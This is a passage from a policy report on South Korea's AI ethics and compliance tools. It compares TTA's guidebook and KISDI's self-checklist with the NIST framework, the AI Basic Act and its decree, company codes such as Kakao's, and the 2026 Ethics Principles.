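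| Missing from the guidebook | NIST subcategory | What it means for the firm |
|---|---|---|
| How much risk the organisation will accept | GOVERN 1.3, MAP 1.5 | It has no agreed limit for judging the supplied model's errors. |
| Whether to go ahead with development or deployment | MANAGE 1.1 | It can finish the checklist without anyone deciding that the model is good enough for the job. |
| Monitoring of pre-trained models | MANAGE 3.2 | It may miss a change in the model's behaviour after an update. |
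| Safe retirement of a system | GOVERN 1.7 | It may have no plan for the day the supplier withdraws the model. |
| A record of remaining risks for buyers and users | MANAGE 1.4 | It may pass on known weaknesses to its own customers without telling them. |
| Environmental impact | MEASURE 2.12 | It has no prompt to ask the supplier about energy use. |

Monitoring is probably the most serious of these gaps. Suppose an insurer runs a customer chatbot on a supplier's model, and the supplier replaces that model with a newer version. The new version is better overall but guesses more often about what a policy covers. The guidebook's items on change concern whether the data source has changed and whether the team retests the model after collecting new data. Its items on outside software concern open-source libraries. The insurer's data and libraries have not changed, so none of these items would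 prompt a new test.

Item 12-2b, on detecting poor performance, might reveal the problem, but only if the insurer happens to measure wrong answers about cover, and only after customers have received some. The insurer would do better to keep a set of test questions, run them on each new version before switching, and name someone who can refuse the switch. A team that used the 2022 Korean text's exception for pretrained models could check little of the data before launch, and would have no reminder to check the model itself afterwards.

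The count of 19 may understate the differences, because some of the matches are loose. TTA paired NIST's subcategory on privacy risk with two items about choosing protected attributes such as sex or age. Those items help a team find discrimination, so a company could answer both well and still have trained its model on private messages without permission. By contrast, NIST's subcategory on explaining a model has 11 matching items.

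### What large companies do instead

Large companies have tended to write their own rules. At the May 2023 meeting where Genesis Lab spoke about the guidebook, Naver presented an ethics code it had written with Seoul National University, and LG presented its own principles.

Kakao, which runs Korea's main messaging app, is a more recent and detailed case. In October 2026 it introduced six principles called SPIRIT: safety, privacy, inclusion, responsibility, user agency, and transparency and reliability. Its NORMA guide turns them into tasks for staff. Kakao started from the three values and seven principles in the government's 2026 Ethics Principles and added detail for its own services, according to ZDNet Korea's *카카오, 윤리 원칙·이행 가이드 공개* (2026).

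Kakao therefore relied on the state for general principles but wrote its own checklist, which it plans to apply by the end of 2026. A team describes the service, screens it for risks, then judges whether the necessary controls are in place. Much of the new material concerns agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks for a user. Kakao sorts their risks into five areas: who has control, the agent's goals, its permissions, the resources it uses and its interactions. *사람 대신 일하는 AI, 통제는 어떻게* (Financial News, 2026) gives the example of an agent that might read information beyond what the user allowed. TTA's 2023 general edition has no item on an agent's permissions, so Kakao had a practical reason to write its own checklist.

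Neither newspaper mentions KISDI's self-checklist or TTA's guidebook as a source for NORMA. Kakao's staff may well have read both, but the company needed them less than a start-up would. It published its first ethics charter in 2018, before either tool existed, and had already required the whole group to use another safety checklist.

Kakao also had seven outside experts check that its rules were consistent with Korean and international norms. The guide's outside contributors included the head of the state's AI Safety Institute. Neither state tool requires such a review. But Kakao invited these experts, and they reviewed its rules rather than its products, which are harder to get right.

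Large exporters that want outside proof can also seek certificates backed by foreign or international organisations. LG AI Research became Korea's first authorised assessor for CertifAIEd, a scheme run by the international engineering body IEEE, and supported the certification of LG Electronics' ThinQ ON, according to IEEE SA's *LG AI Research’s 2025 Ethical Priorities*. One LG company therefore helped assess another's product, although IEEE also conducted its own review. Samsung received a joint certificate from the Korean Standards Association and the international certifier Nemko, which promotes its mark as a help with the EU's AI rules in *Samsung Earns Korea's First AI Trust Mark Certification*. KT, whose business is mainly in Korea, had more reason to choose TTA's certificate.

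## What do the tools count for under the AI Basic Act?

A completed KISDI self-checklist, a completed TTA guidebook or a certificate from CAT, TTA's certification scheme, can help as evidence that a company complies with the AI Basic Act, South Korea's general AI statute, but none of them proves compliance. The guidebook helps most because MSIT used it as a main source for its guidance on high-impact AI. The self-checklist is weaker evidence because the government replaced the ethics standards behind it in August 2026.

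### The provisions that affect the tools

The National Assembly passed the Act on 26 December 2024, and the government promulgated it on 21 January 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026. In the current text (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026), most of the relevant provisions are in Chapter 4, on ethics and trustworthiness.

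Some of the Act's provisions encourage voluntary efforts. Article 27 is the legal basis for national ethics principles, and Article 28 allows organisations to set up their own ethics committees. Article 30 provides for government support for verification and certification. It also requires companies that offer high-impact AI to try to have it certified beforehand, and public bodies that want to use such AI to give priority to certified products.

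Other provisions impose duties. Under Article 31, a company must tell users in advance that a product runs on high-impact or generative AI. Article 32 covers the safety of very large systems. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* lists the criteria for these systems: more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad effect on fundamental rights. Few Korean companies are likely to meet them. Article 34 sets out the duties of companies that provide high-impact AI, and under Article 35 they should try to assess its effects on fundamental rights.

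High-impact AI is AI that may significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights and is used in a listed field. CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists fields including health care, medical devices, energy, transport, student assessment, and decisions about jobs and loans. The invented hiring program from the guidebook example would therefore very likely count. A chatbot for casual conversation, such as Iruda, probably would not, but its maker would still have to tell users that it runs on generative AI. A company that is unsure may ask the science minister to confirm whether its AI is high-impact.

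The penalties are small. The blog post *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine for failing to tell users about AI at 30 million won, about US$21,000. MSIT can also fine a company that ignores an order to stop or correct something, so neglecting the Article 34 duties could eventually lead to a fine.

MSIT has announced a grace period of at least one year, during which it will generally defer fines and investigations. The International Trade Administration notes an exception for serious social harm, such as loss of life or human rights violations. If MSIT counts the year from the Act's first day, the grace period will end in late January 2027 at the earliest. The Act's duties have applied since January 2026, so a company that waits for the first fines before it starts keeping records will be late.

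### How the guidebook entered official guidance

The government published a draft enforcement decree in September 2025, then released draft notices and guidelines for consultation, according to the Korean law firm Bae, Kim & Lee. One guideline, MSIT's *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, covers the duties of companies that provide high-impact AI. An unofficial copy dates from before the Act took effect, so the final version may differ in detail.

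MSIT named TTA's guidebook, the American NIST framework and the EU's AI Act as the three main sources for this guideline. It chose the guidebook because the questions are practical, suit the abilities of Korean companies and follow the government's ethics standards. KISDI's self-checklist is not among the three. MSIT also borrowed a scoring method from another TTA publication, a 2024 framework for general-purpose AI. A company scores each risk from 1 to 3 on how far it conflicts with human values, when it would appear and how many people it would affect, then multiplies the three scores. A risk with scores of 2, 3 and 2 gets 12 out of a possible 27.

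The guideline lists the matching guidebook requirements for each duty in Article 34. MSIT used the numbering of TTA's 2023 standard, which differs slightly from that of the 2023 general edition. The table uses the general edition's numbers.

| Legal duty | Closest guidebook material | Did MSIT make the match? | What the Act or decree adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell users in advance that the product runs on AI (Article 31) | 15-2a, telling users they are dealing with an AI | No; the match rests on similar wording | A fine for failing to do so |
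| Manage risks | 01 Risk management; 02 AI governance; part of 15 on correct use | Yes | The company must publish its main policy and who is responsible |
| Explain results, the main criteria and the training data, as far as technically possible | 04 Detailed information about data; 10 Explanation of the model and its results | Yes | The company must publish the main points of its plan for explanations |
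| Have people manage and supervise the AI | 12 Safe mode and notification of problems | Yes | The company must publish the supervisor's name and contact details |
| Keep documents on safety and trustworthiness | 14 Traceability and change history | Yes | The company must keep them for five years |

Article 34 also includes a duty to protect users, which MSIT matched with test planning, defences against attacks and the safe mode.

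Unlike the voluntary tools, the decree requires a company to post the main points of its arrangements at its office or on its website, though it may leave out trade secrets. A customer or journalist can then at least check whether the company has a supervisor.

MSIT's lists include ten of the guidebook's 15 requirements, but none of the three on removing bias. If the invented hiring company answered only the matched questions, it might never find out that its program passes fewer women than men. Elsewhere in the guideline, MSIT tells companies to identify the groups an AI system affects and analyse whether its benefits and risks fall unevenly on them. A careful team would find the difference in pass rates that way, but it would do better to answer the guidebook's bias questions as well.

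MSIT's advice on using models built by others is better than the 2023 guidebook's. MSIT advises companies that use an open-source model to record its name and version, watch for updates and licence changes, and update their explanations when the model changes. They can also plan how to switch quickly to another model. This partly fills the monitoring gap found in the comparison with the NIST framework. The advice matters because a company that builds a high-impact system on a general-purpose model takes on the duties of a developer, even if it trained nothing itself.

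### Proof, presumption or evidence

The guideline has no legal force of its own, as MSIT states in the introduction. MSIT's official notice contains more detailed rules, but Article 34 only lets the minister recommend that companies follow them. A company could therefore complete every guidebook item that MSIT matched with a duty and still fail to comply with the Act.

Article 34 of the Act treats a company as having met its duties if it has taken equivalent measures under another statute, but only for the corresponding duties. An annex to the decree sets out when this applies. The self-checklist and the guidebook are not statutes, and CAT is a voluntary scheme, so none of them qualifies.

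The decree has a separate rule for companies that use a system someone else developed. If the developer has already dealt with risk management, explanation and user protection, the company counts as having done so to the same extent, provided it does not significantly change what the system does. The rule does not cover human supervision or record-keeping, so an employer that offers a service based on a bought hiring program would still have to name a supervisor and keep its own records.

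The guidebook is most useful for those records. MSIT provides a standard form, the "safety and trust document" (안전신뢰문서), but lets companies adapt it and cite existing internal documents that cover the same content. A completed guidebook could be one of these documents if the company attaches the reasons, test results and decisions behind its answers. Ticked boxes alone would be of little use, because the decree requires companies to document the basis for what they did.

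If the hiring company answered "yes" to item 12-1c, on human intervention, it would need to record in its legal file who can stop the program, how to reach that person and what triggers a review. If it answered "no" to a question and launched the program anyway, the completed checklist could count against it by showing that the company knew about the problem.

The self-checklist is less useful as legal evidence because its questions are broader. It might show that, before building a product, a company considered whom the product would affect, which is relevant to risk management. It would do little to document how the finished system works.

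A CAT certificate carries somewhat more weight because it comes from outside the company. In the guideline, MSIT says companies above a certain size should have their measures evaluated by an independent internal unit or certified by an independent outside body. A certificate would fit the second option, but the company would still need to check that TTA examined the system and version it is selling. The company would also have to publish its arrangements and name a supervisor, whatever the certificate covered.

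Certification may help with sales to public bodies under Article 30, which is separate from a newer preference for AI products in general. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) describes the draft rules for that newer preference, due to take effect on 21 July 2026. A product qualifies if the national AI promotion association confirms that it uses AI technology, or if MSIT lists it in a notice. The association's confirmation is not evidence that the AI is safe or fair. The law firm's summary does not mention TTA's certification.

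### The Ethics Principles of August 2026

While companies were adjusting to the Act, MSIT and KISDI were rewriting the ethics standards. *과기정통부, AI 윤리원칙 6년 만에 손질... '국민 우려 해소'에 방점* (최, 2026) reported that they published a first draft in May 2026 and received 116 written comments. They presented a second draft, which added a separate principle of accountability, at a public debate in Seoul on 14 August.

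The final text of the principles is dated 21 August. Three days later, MSIT announced that a meeting of science and technology ministers had adopted it, according to *정부, 'AI 윤리원칙' 제정…인간중심성·안전성·신뢰성 등 7대 원칙 제시* (정, 2026). The principles are based on Article 27 of the Act, which gives them a statutory basis that the 2020 standards lacked. But the joint ministries state that the principles are a voluntary norm without legal force and do not replace any law.

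The text has three values and seven principles. Two of the values, human dignity and the common good, remain from 2020. The third, the sustainability of humanity, replaces "fitness of technology for its purpose" and covers the environment, future generations, democracy and international peace. The seven principles replace the ten core requirements. The matches below are approximate and based on subject.

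| 2026 principle | Nearest 2020 requirements | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centredness | Human rights | Avoid excessive reliance on AI; define its role and let people intervene |
| Privacy protection | Privacy; data management | Support people's right to decide how others use their data |
| Fairness and inclusiveness | Respect for diversity; solidarity | Recognise that everyone with a stake has a right to join the discussion |
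| Accountability | Accountability | Give people who suffer harm a real remedy; expect more of powerful organisations |
| Safety | Safety; no harm | Prevent damage to property; guard against the distortion of public opinion |
| Reliability | No close match | Set a minimum level of performance; keep AI within its purpose and permissions |
| Transparency | Transparency | Share the AI's level of risk and the criteria behind its judgements |

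Reliability is the most useful addition for a company that builds products. A team has to decide how well a system must perform for its intended use, and then keep checking it in service. The new principle also covers acceptable risk and an AI agent's permissions in outline, both of which are missing from TTA's 2023 guidebook, but it sets no figures for either.

The ministries also made some of the wording firmer. In the three safety clauses, they no longer ask only for effort, as was the case in 2020. But they still ask people to "try" in eight of the 20 clauses under the seven principles, including all three on fairness and the one on explaining an AI's judgements. As in 2020, the ministries declined to rank the principles and left conflicts between them to discussion among the people involved.

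The government now expects more of users. The accompanying notes assign separate roles to suppliers, users, and government and society. Users, for example, should not bypass safety features, and should disclose AI's part in work they share where the context calls for it. This is a considerable change from a self-checklist for planners and managers, who have little control over how each customer behaves. Money Today's *Draft of AI Ethics Principles Released* reports that MSIT's Choi Woo-seok (최우석) presented AI as essential infrastructure whose use is no longer optional.

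### Objections and the promised checklists

Civic groups at the August debate wanted people affected by AI to have clearer rights. ZDNet Korea reports that Lee Ji-eun of the campaign group People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy called for notice, participation and a way to challenge decisions, and for independent audits inside companies. Hong Yoon-hee, who heads the non-profit Muui, objected that "inclusiveness" can sound like charity towards minorities. She proposed using a different term or explicitly describing accessibility as a right of all citizens.

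The final text met some of these demands. It keeps the word "inclusiveness" but has a clause on equal access to AI and another on remedies for harm. The notes recommend that companies set up ways for people to request explanations and challenge important decisions, but they do not recommend independent internal audits.

Industry had different worries. Kim Kyung-hoon, Kakao's AI safety lead, questioned a reference to disclosing training data because legislators had not settled the matter and the principles might influence them. The final transparency principle does not mention disclosure, but the notes say suppliers should provide information on the source and use of protected material such as copyrighted works. The joint ministries add that nobody should read the notes as creating new duties. This gives Kakao some reassurance, although campaigners for a disclosure law could still cite the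 passage on protected material.

Smaller companies need more practical help. Kim Hyun-joo of the Korea AI & Software Industry Association (KOSA) said that companies mostly ask whether their own service is covered and how the rules affect it, and that small firms rarely have staff for AI ethics. She wanted a detailed commentary and online advice. The 2020 tools have the same problem, because a small firm may spend hours on general questions before it learns whether it has any legal duty. A firm would save time by starting with the Act's list of high-impact fields and turning to the guidebook afterwards.

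Others doubted that the principles would change much. In The Korea Times article *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity*, Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs a centre for AI policy at Gachon University, called the principles a declaration of values, with no sanctions for ignoring them. He thought industries and companies should write more concrete codes. An unnamed industry official said companies had to do most of what was in the principles anyway. That may be true of large developers, but it is less convincing for firms that have only recently added AI to their products.

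MSIT did not dispute the lack of force. Lee Jin-soo, its AI policy officer, called the law a hard norm and the principles a soft one. Money Today quotes Choi Woo-seok's more ambitious argument that further regulation would be unnecessary if people followed the principles properly. To test that argument, the government would need to know how many companies follow the principles, which a private checklist does not show.

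To provide practical detail, the government promised a commentary with examples in the second half of 2026. It also promised teaching materials and new self-checklists for companies. The Korea Times also reports plans for checklists for particular sectors. The August announcements set no date for any of the checklists.

The principles do not mention KISDI's old self-checklist or TTA's guidebook, so they neither withdraw nor revise them. The change affects the guidebook less than the self-checklist, because the four ethical requirements TTA chose from the 2020 standards all have close counterparts in the new text. A company that still uses the self-checklist should add its own questions on excessive reliance, minimum performance, the permissions it gives an AI system, and remedies for people harmed by the system.
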